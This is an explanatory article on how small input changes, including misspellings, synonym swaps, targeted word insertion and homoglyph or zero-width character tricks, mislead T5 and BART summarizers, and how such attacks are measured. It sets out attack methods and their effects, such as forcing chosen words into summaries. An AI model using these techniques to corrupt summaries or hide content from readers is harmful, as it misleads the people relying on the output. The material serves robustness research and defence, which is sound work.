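# How Small Input Changes Mislead T5 and BART Summarizers

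## How T5 and BART turn a document into a summary

T5 and BART are language models that take one text as input and write another as output. Google researchers released T5 and Facebook researchers released BART in October 2019, and both soon became standard tools for automatic summarization. Both summarize abstractively, which means they write a summary in new wording, whereas an extractive summarizer copies sentences from the source.

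Changes to a document that a human reader would hardly notice, which researchers call perturbations, can cause errors in both models' summaries. A misspelling, a synonym, an invisible character or a moved sentence can make the summary omit the document's main point, name the wrong party or add a detail that isn't in the document. Most perturbation experiments on T5 and BART date from 2024 or earlier, and they are easier to follow with some knowledge of how the models produce a summary.

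### Tokens

Both models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the list. Frequent words have their own number, but rare words, unusual names and misspellings usually don't, so the tokenizer splits them into shorter pieces that do.

Each model's list of pieces is based on statistics about text. *BART* (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses the list from GPT-2, an earlier model by OpenAI. OpenAI built that list with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes (a plain English letter is one byte), joins the two neighboring pieces that occur together most often, and repeats the step tens of thousands of times. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes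 T5's list of 32,000 pieces, which was made with a tool called SentencePiece from web text that was mostly English with some German, French and Romanian.

A token's number holds no information about its letters. Two words that differ in one letter may have unrelated numbers, or one may be a single token and the other three. Look-alike and invisible characters, covered in a later section, also break words up.

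### The encoder and the decoder

T5 and BART are encoder-decoder models. The encoder reads the whole input, and the decoder writes the output one token at a time. Both parts are transformers, a type of network built around an operation called attention.

The encoder first replaces each token number with a vector, a list of numbers that the model has learned for that token. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes a weighted average of the other vectors into each one, with larger weights for tokens that match it better, and a small network transforms the result. The larger BART model has 12 such layers in the encoder and 12 in the decoder, with vectors of 1,024 numbers. T5 comes in five sizes, from 60 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the layers) to about 11 billion. The last encoder layer outputs one vector per token, the encoder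 state, which depends on the token itself and on all the tokens before and after it.

Attention alone ignores word order, so both models add information about position. BART uses a learned vector for each position in the sequence. T5 adjusts the attention score between two tokens based on the distance between them, and treats all distances beyond 128 tokens alike.

The decoder has a second kind of attention, cross-attention, which connects it to the document. At step $t$ it computes

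$$a_t = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q_t K^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = a_t V$$

Here the query $q_t$ comes from the decoder's current state, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the encoder states, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax turns the matching scores into positive weights that add up to one, so the decoder receives a blend of encoder states weighted toward those that best match its query. The decoder uses that blend and the tokens it has already written to calculate a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

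### Beam search

The probability of a whole summary $y$ for a document $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

The simplest way to generate a summary is to choose the most likely token at every step. Beam search instead keeps several unfinished candidates, repeatedly extends each by one token and keeps the best few, then returns the one with the highest score. Lewis and colleagues kept five candidates with BART, and Raffel and colleagues kept four for summarization with T5.

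Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose the summary so far reads "ministers meet", and the decoder gives "in" a probability of 0.5 and "for" a probability of 0.4. After "in", the most likely place name gets 0.3. After "for", the word "conference" gets 0.6. The second path wins by 0.24 to 0.15, although choosing one word at a time would have discarded it at the first step. If the 0.6 falls to 0.35, the path through "for" scores only 0.14, and the summary names a place instead of a conference. The probabilities change smoothly, but the choice flips when one path's score passes the other's, so a modest shift inside the model can produce an entirely different sentence.

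Beam search ranks candidate summaries by the probability the model assigns them. Each additional token multiplies this score by a number below one, which disadvantages long candidates, so both teams corrected for length. Neither added a check against the document, so beam search can select a false summary if it scores highest.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Training sets the parameters in two stages, as Google Research's *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5* (2020) describes. The model is first pre-trained on abundant unlabeled text, then fine-tuned on a smaller labeled set for a particular task.

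In pre-training, BART learns to repair damaged text. Lewis and colleagues took 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web pages, masked 30% of the tokens in each document and shuffled its sentences. They replaced each masked span, of random length averaging three tokens, with a single mask, so the model also had to predict how many tokens were missing. The decoder had to reproduce the full original document.

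T5 learns to fill in gaps in text. Pre-training removes 15% of the tokens, in spans of three on average, and replaces each span with a distinct placeholder. The decoder writes only the missing pieces. In an example from Raffel and colleagues, the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" loses "for inviting" and "last", and the correct output is those words between markers. Raffel and colleagues trained the final models on about a trillion tokens this way, and also mixed labeled tasks, including summarization, into the pre-training.

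Fine-tuning turns either model into a summarizer. It uses pairs of documents and reference summaries, and raises the probability of each reference token given the document and the reference tokens before it. When the model summarizes a new document, it has no reference, so the decoder relies on the tokens it has already generated. If an early token is wrong, the decoder generates the rest of the summary from an opening that may never have appeared in the training pairs.

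Researchers partly know how much pre-training and fine-tuning each contribute. Raffel and colleagues trained one version of their baseline model on news summaries without pre-training. It scored 17.60 on ROUGE-2, a measure of the two-word phrases that a summary shares with the reference, against 19.24 for the pre-trained version. By that measure, training on document-summary pairs alone can achieve most of the pre-trained model's performance on a large news dataset.

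Input length is also limited. T5 was trained on sequences of 512 tokens. Its relative positions allow longer inputs in principle, but many users cut documents off there. The released BART models have position vectors for 1,024 tokens and cannot take more without modification. Text beyond the cutoff has no influence on the summary. Inserting text near the top of a long document can therefore push sentences at the bottom past the cutoff. Misspellings can have the same effect on a smaller scale because they take up more tokens.

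### The datasets

Eight collections of documents and summaries recur in the experiments.

| Dataset | Input | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | Opening sentence of a news agency report | The report's headline |
| CNN/DailyMail | News article | A few highlight sentences, often close to the article's wording |
| XSum | BBC news article | One sentence, mostly in new words |
| Multi-News | Several news articles on one event | A summary by a professional editor |
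| Multi-XScience | Abstracts of a scientific paper and of papers it cites | A passage from the paper's related-work section |
| TweetSumm | Customer-support conversation on Twitter | A short account of the conversation |
| TODSum | Dialogue that crowdworkers wrote to a scenario, such as finding a restaurant | A short account of the dialogue |
| SAMSum | Chat between two or more friends | A short account of the chat |

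The CNN/DailyMail and XSum datasets differ in ways that matter for robustness. On CNN/DailyMail, copying the first three sentences of the article gives a ROUGE-1 score (overlap of single words) of 40.42, not far below BART's 44.16. On XSum, copying them scores only 16.30, compared with BART's 45.14. Fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail therefore encourages a model to draw on the opening of a document, a tendency known as lead bias.

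Input length differs even more. Chen, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, report an average of 70 words for Gigaword and 700 for CNN/DailyMail. They also found that summarizers of short documents were more easily misled, and suggested that each word matters more in a shorter text. Gupta, Gunasekara and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Robustness of Dialogue Summarization Models*, fine-tuned the large BART and a 220-million-parameter T5 separately on each dialogue dataset. "BART" in these studies thus refers to several summarizers with a common origin, and a result for one need not hold for another.

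### One misspelling, step by step

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the large version of BART on Gigaword and published an example in which changing one letter of the input changed the summary. The input was a sentence about ministers from the European Union and its Mediterranean neighbors who had gathered "here under heavy security" on a Monday for an unprecedented conference on economic and political cooperation. For the clean sentence, BART generated "eu mediterranean nations meet for first-ever conference on cooperation". When the researchers changed "conference" to "confecence", it generated "eu mediterranean ministers meet in greece under heavy security".

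The second summary omits the conference and its subject and adds a country, "greece". The input gives the location only as "here". The event was probably the Euro-Mediterranean Conference that opened in Barcelona on Monday, November 27, 1995, in which case "greece" is false as well as unsupported.

The misspelling first changes the token sequence. BART's vocabulary has a token for "conference" but not for "confecence", so the tokenizer splits the misspelling into pieces. Chen and colleagues do not list the pieces, but a likely split is "conf", "ec" and "ence". None of these means anything like a meeting, since "conf" also begins "confirm" and "confuse", and "ence" ends hundreds of nouns. If that split is right, the sentence is also two tokens longer, so each word of "on economic and political cooperation" moves two places later and gets a different position vector.

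In the encoder, self-attention connects every token with every other, so the new pieces affect the states of all the words around them, including correctly spelled ones. How far the states moved in this sentence is unknown. Chen and colleagues measured drift, but in the decoder and on 20 other inputs with substituted words. The context still helps identify the misspelled word, because an "unprecedented" something "on economic and political cooperation" is almost certainly a conference, a summit or a meeting. Human readers repair the word from such clues.

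The effect on cross-attention can only be inferred. On the clean input, the state for "conference" probably matched strongly when the decoder was producing the name of the event. On the misspelled input, three weaker states take its place, and more of the attention weight may go to "ministers" and "heavy security". Both phrases appear word for word in the output, which fits this account. But that is weak evidence, because the account was formed after seeing the output, and Chen and colleagues published no attention weights for the example.

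Both summaries begin with "eu mediterranean". The third word is "nations" in one and "ministers" in the other, and both continue with "meet". The next word is "for" in one and "in" in the other. A headline needs a purpose after "for", and the document gives one, but after "in" it most likely needs a place, which the document doesn't give. The decoder takes its earlier output as input, so each output token influences those after it and errors can accumulate, which Chen and colleagues point to as one source of the damage. One guess is that the decoder produced "greece" because Greece is a Mediterranean country and a member of the European Union, so the word had probably occurred near "eu" and "mediterranean" many times in the training text.

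BART adds such details to undamaged text as well. Lewis and colleagues praised its summaries of recent news for using background knowledge that the articles did not spell out, such as that the power company PG&E operates in California. In the same set of examples, BART attributed a study of coral reefs to the journal *Science*, which the article did not support. Both outputs plausibly come from one mechanism, which completes a sentence with whatever usually goes with its words. Because BART already had that tendency, the misspelling only had to weaken the continuation that the document supported.

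A still more modest possibility is that the summary mentioning Greece was already among the candidates for the clean sentence, ranked just below the winner, and the misspelling reversed their order. Two fairly simple tests would help to decide. One is to print all the candidates for both inputs. The other is to rerun the misspelled sentence with the encoder states around "confecence" replaced by those from the clean run. If "greece" disappeared in the second test, the damage would lie in those states.

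### Whether pre-training should have protected BART

BART repaired billions of damaged words in pre-training, so it would seem likely to cope with one wrong letter. Its pre-training rewards inferring a missing word from the words around it, as a reader does with "confecence". If that word had been masked, the pre-trained model would have had a good chance of filling the gap with "conference" or something close.

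BART, however, was trained on a different kind of damage. Lewis and colleagues tried five types: masking tokens, deleting them, replacing spans with a single mask, shuffling sentences, and rotating a document so that it starts at a random token. All five treat tokens as whole units, and none changes a letter inside a word. A mask also marks where something is missing, whereas a misspelling appears as three ordinary tokens in an odd combination, which the model has to detect before it can compensate. Deletion is the closest of the five to a misspelling in this respect, because it leaves no marker either. It did slightly better than token masking on summarization in the trials, but the final recipe used only span masking and sentence shuffling.

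Web text contains plenty of real misspellings, but pre-training teaches BART to reproduce the original document, including its errors. If a web page had "confecence", BART was trained to output "confecence". Such examples can teach a model which words tend to appear around a misspelling, which may help somewhat, but they never train it to correct the misspelling.

Fine-tuning then trains the decoder to summarize uncorrupted documents instead of restoring corrupted text. Nothing in this stage rewards repair, so the model may lose some of its ability to do it. When Chen and colleagues replaced words in the Gigaword test set with common human typing and spelling errors, BART's scores fell markedly on every measure they used. This is evidence against any general protection from pre-training. However, they did not test a version of BART that had skipped the repair task, so we don't know whether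 it would have done even worse.

### T5 and BART in 2026

Summarization is now done largely with chat models, which are decoder-only. They have no separate encoder, and a single stack of layers processes the document and the summary as one continuous text. The guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that decoder-only models have mostly replaced encoder-decoder models for general purposes, although the older design can still have advantages where input and output are clearly separate, as in summarization.

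The shift also shows in Transformers, the Hugging Face programming library that most people use to run T5 and BART. Version 5, released in January 2026, removed the library's ready-made summarization function. According to an answer in *Issue with summarization and translation pipeline*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, the official advice is to use chat models instead. The older models are still available, but using them takes a little more code.

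People still use these models. Hugging Face also hosts them, and its entry for Facebook's *bart-large-cnn*, a BART fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, showed 1,306,998 downloads in September 2026. The entry doesn't give the period for that count, and automated systems may download a model many times, so the count doesn't show how many people use it. The public demonstrations linked to the model give a better idea of how people use it. They include summarizers for news pages, PDF files, video transcripts and terms of service.

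The encoder-decoder design has also found new uses, including in diffusion language models, which fill in many masked positions over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares designs for these models. In its experiments, a separate encoder and decoder did better than a single stack trained with the same amount of computation.

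The most direct successors to T5 come from Google. *T5Gemma* (2025) starts from the trained parameters of Gemma 2, a decoder-only model, and adapts them to an encoder and a decoder. *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, December 2025) does the same with Gemma 3 and adds image input. According to Google's announcement, the model accepts up to 128,000 tokens, so it can take in the whole of a long report that T5 or BART would have had to cut. On tests with long inputs, the largest version averaged 62.5 after light fine-tuning, against 50.1 for the corresponding Gemma 3. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the T5Gemma 2 model is larger, with about 7 billion parameters in total (4 billion each in the encoder and decoder, which share their token vectors).

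Google released only pre-trained versions of these models, for developers to fine-tune. The models are still pre-trained to fill in masked spans, and one of the task's five variants uses T5's old settings, which mask 15% of tokens in spans averaging three tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on reasoning, code, languages, images and long documents, but not on summarization or misspelled input.

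## What counts as an adversarial change, and how its effect is measured

One wrong letter in "conference" turned BART's correct headline into a false one. How much researchers can learn about a model from such a case depends on how they chose the change and measured its effect.

### The search for a damaging change

Researchers usually define an adversarial perturbation as the answer to a search problem. Among all the documents that differ only slightly from the original, the attacker looks for the one that makes the correct summary least likely. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, slightly rearranged, the attacker solves

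$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{x'} \left[-\log P(y \mid x'; \theta)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(x', x) \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original document, $x'$ is a changed version of it, and $y$ is the correct summary, in practice the dataset's reference summary. $P(y \mid x'; \theta)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to $y$ given $x'$. The negative logarithm turns a low probability into a high number (0.24 becomes 1.4, and 0.01 becomes 4.6), so the maximum is at the document that makes the correct summary least likely. $R$ is the distance between the two documents, for example the number of changed words, and the attack budget $\epsilon$ is the limit on that distance.

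Chen and colleagues allowed one changed word per document on Gigaword and 5% of the tokens on CNN/DailyMail. With ten candidate replacements for each word, a 70-word text has 700 one-word variants, and a computer can try them all. A 700-word article with 35 changed words has about $10^{94}$ variants. Attacks on longer documents therefore search only some of the variants and may miss the worst one, so a failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe.

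Some attacks set no fixed limit on how much of the input can change. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) attacked summarizers built on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. It minimized $L(x+\delta) + \lambda R(\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the change to the word vectors, $L$ is a penalty for missing the attacker's goal, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily larger changes are penalized. The number of changed words is therefore a result of the experiment.

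Such differences make success rates hard to compare. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two attacks that swap synonyms to fool programs that classify reviews as positive or negative. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than GeneticAttack, but it also accepted looser synonyms. When Morris and colleagues applied the same rules to both, GeneticAttack's search was more successful.

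The definition also doesn't account for meaning. If $R$ counts changed words, replacing "approved" with "rejected" gives the same $R$ as replacing it with "endorsed". A low probability for $y$ doesn't guarantee a false summary either, since the model may assign a higher probability to another accurate wording.

### When a different summary is the right response

A model that summarizes a rejected plan as rejected has made no mistake, even if the original document called the plan approved. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, turned this into a condition: a change exposes a weakness only if it doesn't legitimately call for a different output. They worked on translation, and proposed a simple score for an attack:

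$$S = s_{\text{src}} + d_{\text{tgt}}$$

Let $s_{\text{src}}$ be the similarity between the original and changed inputs, and $d_{\text{tgt}}$ the relative fall in similarity between the model's output and the reference translation. Both lie between 0 and 1, and $S$ is their sum. The attack succeeds if $S$ is above 1, because the output has then lost more similarity than the input. In one French example, misspelling three words left an input similarity of 0.81 but reduced the output to the fragment "de plus.", which lowered its similarity to the reference by 84%, so $S = 0.81 + 0.84 = 1.65$.

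Michel and colleagues compared three ways of choosing replacement words. Unrestricted replacement did the most damage to the translations, but it could also change the source's meaning, for example by turning the French for "why do this?" into "building do this?". Swapping letters inside words did less damage overall, but more of that damage came from the model's errors rather than from changes to the source's meaning. It was the only method with an average $S$ above 1 for every model and language pair.

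The score is less useful for summarization, where inputs are long. If one word in a 700-word article changes from "approved" to "rejected", $s_{\text{src}}$ measured by shared words is still above 0.99, so almost any fall in the output's score counts as a success. A better test is whether the old summary would still be correct for the new document. This test also allows for changes to minor details that alter the document's meaning but don't belong in a summary.

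In *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2024) altered the opening sentences of news articles and scientific abstracts and counted how often the summary then left those sentences out. They illustrate several changes with the sentence "Anissa Weier is brought into court for a hearing last month".

In one version, "listening" replaces "hearing". The words are synonyms when they refer to sound, but only "hearing" can mean a court proceeding. Most readers would work out what the writer meant, so the old summary is arguably still correct. But leaving out such an odd sentence isn't clearly an error.

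Another version deletes "court", so that Weier "is brought into for a hearing". A reader may guess the missing word, but a summary that doesn't mention a court is accurate to the text the model received. Whether the model should guess depends on the use. Guessing seems right for a hasty chat message but risky for a contract. *Sometimes We Want Translationese* (2021) addresses a similar choice in translation. It scrambles the word order of a sentence and scores the translation twice, against a normal reference to reward repairing the order and against an equally scrambled one to reward reproducing the damage.

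Deleting a letter can be worse than deleting a word. In a third version, losing one letter turns "Weier" into "Weir", which is also a surname, so a summary that copies its input exactly names the wrong person.

Thota and Nilizadeh also moved the first document in a set to the end. This meets Michel and colleagues' condition better than the other cases do, because it changes no words and several articles about one event usually have no natural order. However, a summary that draws on the remaining articles may be just as good. The lost sentence shows that the model is sensitive to order, but showing that it was misled requires checking what the new summary states.

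The condition matters less when a summary is false for both the original and the changed document, because the model has then made an error whether or not the change altered the meaning. BART's unsupported "greece" is an example.

### Kinds of attack

The search described above looks for a worst case, while testing random changes estimates how often ordinary errors cause trouble, provided that those errors resemble the random changes. Suppose that 7 of the 700 one-word variants of a text ruin its summary. A perfect search will always find one of the 7, but a variant picked at random will ruin the summary only 1% of the time.

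Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, misspelled each word with a probability of 0.1, by deleting, inserting or substituting a letter. One English-to-German model kept 74% of its translation score. This loss came from random misspellings, without anyone searching for the most harmful ones.

Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack aims only to make the output worse or different. Cheng and colleagues considered this too easy, because replacing "the" with "a" in the output could count. They required a different word at every position of the summary, and achieved this for 86.0% of their Gigaword texts by changing an average of 2.17 input words. Meeting this requirement does not always mean the summary got worse, because an accurate summary in different words would also meet it.

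A targeted attack is meant to produce a particular result. Cheng and colleagues forced chosen words into summaries. In one example, they changed "nursing a respiratory infection" to "cops cops respiratory infection" in a sentence about Boris Yeltsin, and the resulting summary was "yeltsin stays home after police arrest". They could insert one chosen word into 99.8% of Gigaword summaries by changing about two words of the input. Inserting three chosen words worked for only 43.0% and took almost nine changes in texts that averaged 30 words, so the input is very unlikely to have kept its meaning.

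Finally, attackers differ in what they know. In a white-box attack they have the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small movement of a word's vector would change the attacker's objective $L$. Michel and colleagues used this to score every possible replacement at once. For a word with vector $\mathbf{w}_i$, they looked for the replacement vector $\mathbf{w}'$ with the largest value of

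$$(\mathbf{w}' - \mathbf{w}_i)^{T}\, \nabla_{\mathbf{w}_i} L$$

This is the dot product of the change in the word's embedding and the gradient of the model's loss. It is only an approximation, because replacing a word often changes the embedding by a large amount. Chen and colleagues also used gradients, so their attack on BART is white-box.

In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the model's parameters and must rely on its outputs or on general knowledge of such models. Thota and Nilizadeh assumed this setting and chose words that were distinctive of the opening sentences and also appeared in the summary. A presentation by Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, also lists gray-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge. An attacker who lacks a private model's parameters can also build a white-box attack on a public model and try it on the private one, which works if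 the attack transfers.

### Measuring how similar two texts are

Most experiments measure damage with an automatic similarity score. Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) introduced the standard one for summaries, based on overlap with the reference. For phrases of $n$ words,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{shared phrases}}{\text{phrases in the reference}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{shared phrases}}{\text{phrases in the generated summary}}$$

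Many papers combine precision $P$ and recall, now written $R$, as $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. ROUGE-1 uses $n = 1$ and ROUGE-2 uses $n = 2$. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

BLEU, a metric from translation, calculates precision for phrases of one to four words, takes the geometric mean, and lowers the result if the output is too short. Attack papers often use it to measure how little the input changed. Like ROUGE in its basic form, it counts only exact matches, so it gives no credit for a synonym.

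BERTScore compares meaning more directly. A language model turns each token into a vector that depends on its context, and each token is then paired with the most similar one in the other text. For a generated summary with token vectors $\hat{v}_j$ and a reference with token vectors $v_i$, precision is

$$P_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_i \cos(\hat{v}_j, v_i)$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens in the generated summary. Recall does the same from the reference's side. "Talks" can now match "conference", but two city names may also match well because they occur in similar contexts.

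The "confecence" example shows the problem with counting words. The table compares three headlines with BART's original one, "eu mediterranean nations meet for first-ever conference on cooperation". BART wrote the middle headline from the misspelled input, and the other two are invented.

| New headline | Accurate? | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| eu asian nations meet for first-ever conference on cooperation | No, wrong party | 0.89 |
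| eu mediterranean ministers meet in greece under heavy security | No, unsupported country | 0.33 |
| european and mediterranean ministers hold unprecedented economic and political talks | Yes | 0.11 |

The accurate headline scores lowest, and the one that names the wrong party scores highest. ROUGE is more reliable as an average over thousands of summaries, but an average can't show which of them are false.

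Michel and colleagues tested how well such scores agree with people. Annotators rated pairs of sentences from 0, for completely different meanings, to 5, for equal meanings in well-formed language. On English outputs, the correlation with these ratings was 0.357 for BLEU and 0.497 for chrF, a score based on short runs of letters. Perfect agreement would be 1, so even chrF was a rough guide. In one example, an attack caused the translation of "It was in July 1969" to omit the month, but the chrF score did not fall because the damaged output happened to share other letters with the reference.

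### Consistency, saliency and faithfulness

Gupta and colleagues use similarity scores to measure three effects of a change. Let $f(x)$ be the model's summary of the original document and $f(x')$ its summary of the changed one.

Consistency compares the two summaries with each other:

$$\Delta z_c = 1 - \text{SCORE}(f(x), f(x'))$$

Saliency compares each with the reference summary $y$, on the assumption that the reference contains the most important information:

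$$\Delta z_s = \frac{\left|\text{SCORE}(y, f(x)) - \text{SCORE}(y, f(x'))\right|}{\text{SCORE}(y, f(x))}$$

Faithfulness compares each with the original document, and uses precision to estimate how much of the summary the document supports:

$$\Delta z_f = \frac{\left|\text{SCORE}(x, f(x)) - \text{SCORE}(x, f(x'))\right|}{\text{SCORE}(x, f(x))}$$

All three measure change, so a higher value means a less robust model. For example, if the score against the reference falls from 0.50 to 0.40, saliency changes by 0.10/0.50, or 20%.

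Consistency can be measured without a reference summary, so it is convenient for new kinds of documents. But Niu and colleagues pointed out for translation that a model can be robust without being consistent, and the same holds for summarization because a good summary can take many forms. In the table, the accurate headline has a ROUGE-1 consistency change of 89%, while the headline with the wrong party has a change of only 11%. A model that makes the same mistake before and after a change is also perfectly consistent. *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation* (2022) reports quality and consistency separately because two systems can translate equally well but differ greatly in how much their wording varies.

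The formulas for saliency and faithfulness use absolute differences, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 gives a 20% change, just as a fall to 0.40 does. If half of a model's summaries improve by that much and half get worse by the same amount, average quality stays the same but the average measured change is 20%. Michel and colleagues instead count any improvement as zero. Niu and colleagues divide the new score by the old one, and *Pseudo-Label Training and Model Inertia in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) subtracts the old score from the new.

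| Score before and after | Absolute change | Improvements set to zero | Ratio | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 → 0.40 | 20% | 20% | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| 0.50 → 0.60 | 20% | 0% | 1.20 | +0.10 |
| 0.02 → 0.05 | 150% | 0% | 2.50 | +0.03 |

The last row shows how a small starting score inflates percentages. Gupta and colleagues say their measures range from 0 to 1, but saliency and faithfulness can exceed 1 when a low score rises. A signed difference avoids both problems and is probably the safest choice, provided the paper also reports the starting score.

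A relative measure can also hide which model is better. Niu and colleagues imagine one model whose BLEU score falls from 40 to 38 under noise and another whose score stays at 37. The second is more robust, but the first still translates noisy text better.

The measured effect also depends on the choice of similarity score. For the same BART summarizer and the same edits to single messages in customer-support conversations, Gupta and colleagues report a faithfulness change of 24.68% with BERTScore, 9.18% with ROUGE-L and 3.37% with SummaC, an automatic check for factual consistency. These percentages do not measure the share of summaries that became false.

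Gupta and colleagues found correlations between 0.84 and 0.94 among their three measures on that dataset, and suggest using consistency or faithfulness when no reference summary is available. This is reasonable for ranking perturbations by their overall effect, but the correlations are weaker support for using consistency to detect errors. All three measures are zero whenever a summary is unchanged, which by itself raises the correlations.

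### What a convincing experiment needs

An experiment should first check that its changes keep the meaning, and people are still the best judges of that. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether edits by the two synonym attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning of a review. They set 4 ("agree") as the minimum, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. One edit turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". When they tightened TextFooler's rules to match human judgment, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, so most of its earlier successes had relied on edits that broke those rules. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) similarly found that many examples from leading attacks would not pass a human quality check.

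Summarization studies vary in how well they check that a change preserves meaning. Cheng and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on 500 changed sentences and concluded that almost all had kept their meaning, because the classifier's result differed for only 2.2%. But sentiment is a small part of meaning. One of their edits replaced "asia's leaders" with "lynn's leaders", which changes who the sentence is about but not its tone.

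Chen and colleagues asked three doctoral students to rate the meaning and grammar of 100 original and 100 attacked documents. The meaning score fell only from 4.4 to 4.1 on Gigaword and to 4.0 on CNN/DailyMail. But the students seem to have rated whether each text made sense by itself, not whether it kept the original's meaning. Otherwise, the originals would presumably have scored 5. A text can still make sense after its meaning changes, as when "bonfire" replaces "wildfire" in one of the published examples.

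Gupta and colleagues asked annotators a better question: whether the reference summary was still valid for each of 480 changed dialogues. The annotators judged that it was for 97.5% of them. This test is almost exactly the condition Michel and colleagues set, adapted to summaries. Thota and Nilizadeh report no human check of this kind.

Whether an adversarial change must also go unnoticed by readers depends on the setting. An obvious misspelling can still affect a system that summarizes thousands of documents that nobody has read.

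An experiment meant to show that a search is effective also needs a control with random changes of the same type and size. If an attack replaces one word with a chosen synonym, the control replaces one word with a random synonym. Chen and colleagues tested common human misspellings as well as chosen synonyms, but they report no control with random synonym changes of the same size. Their results show that the attacked documents produced worse scores, but not how much of the loss came from the search.

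Finally, people need to judge whether the summaries are true. Gupta and colleagues collected human ratings, but the raters compared the two summaries with each other, which can't show whether either is correct. Judges should check each summary against its document, preferably without knowing which version the model received. They should also check summaries of unchanged documents, because BART sometimes invents details without any attack. Suppose they find false statements in 20 of 100 summaries of unchanged documents, 24 after random changes and 35 after chosen ones. The attack has then added 15 false summaries, 11 more than random changes would have added.

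## Look-alike and invisible characters

Researchers who test a summarizer with synonyms or misspellings have to show that the old summary is still correct for the changed text. Look-alike and invisible characters mostly avoid this problem because they change the character codes but leave the words looking the same to a person. If the summary becomes false, the change in codes does not justify the error.

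### How the same words get different codes

Unicode, the standard behind nearly all text on the web, assigns each character a number called a code point. The usual encoding, UTF-8, stores each code point as one to four bytes, and a font turns code points into visible shapes. Different code points can produce the same shapes, so two texts can look identical to a reader but differ for a summarizer, which receives only the code points. *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) describes four kinds of change that exploit this difference.

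An attacker can replace a letter with a homoglyph, a character that looks the same but has a different code. The Latin "a" (U+0061) and the Cyrillic "а" (U+0430), for example, look identical in most fonts.

Invisible characters take up no room on the screen. The zero-width space (U+200B) marks a place where a line may break, and the zero-width joiner and non-joiner control whether neighboring letters connect. An attacker can put these characters anywhere in an English word without changing how the word looks.

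An attacker can insert an extra letter followed by a deletion control character, such as backspace, and some programs will display neither. This trick is less practical than the others because most browsers show traces of it and most programs leave out the deleted text when a user copies a passage.

Direction controls exist because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. They can make a program display characters in a different order from how it stores them. In Boucher's example, the account number in a payment instruction is stored as 1234 but appears on screen as 2134. A summarizer that correctly copied the stored number would contradict what the reader saw in the document.

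### What each tokenizer does with them

BART's tokenizer works on bytes, using the same scheme as GPT-2. Hugging Face's documentation page *Normalizers* explains that this scheme gives each of the 256 byte values its own symbol, so it can process any input without a token for unknown text. In base 16, the Latin "a" is the single byte 61, and the Cyrillic one is the pair D0 B0. If an attacker puts the Cyrillic letter into "bank", BART's tokenizer can't use its token for the whole word and probably splits it into "b", the Cyrillic letter and "nk". A zero-width space in the middle of a word adds three bytes, E2 80 8B.

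According to Hugging Face, T5's tokenizer replaces anything outside its vocabulary with an unknown token. That vocabulary comes from English, German, French and Romanian text, so it may well lack some Cyrillic letters. If it lacks the one that looks like "a", a "bank" spelled with that letter reaches the model as something like "b?nk", and the model has to guess from context whether the word is "bank", "bonk" or "bunk". BART, by contrast, receives a distinct code for the Cyrillic letter and might have learned from web text that it sometimes stands in for "a".

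T5's tokenizer also cleans text before splitting it. SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule* describes a default rule that replaces many variant characters with their ordinary forms and tidies spaces. The model file stores the rule that the tokenizer applies, and T5's file most likely contains this default. docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.23.1* shows Hugging Face's code for the same clean-up of spaces and control characters. The code turns zero-width spaces and joiners into ordinary spaces and drops backspaces, but its list doesn't include the direction overrides.

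| Hidden change | BART's tokenizer | T5's tokenizer, with the default clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic "а" for Latin "a" | Keeps the Cyrillic letter as bytes | Keeps the letter if the vocabulary has it, otherwise gives an unknown token |
| Zero-width space inside a word | Keeps it as extra bytes | Splits the word with an ordinary space |
| Extra "X" and a backspace | Keeps both | Drops the backspace and keeps the "X" |
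| Direction override | Keeps the control and the stored order | Keeps the stored order |
| Wide "Ａ" from East Asian fonts | Keeps it as a separate character | Changes it to "A" |

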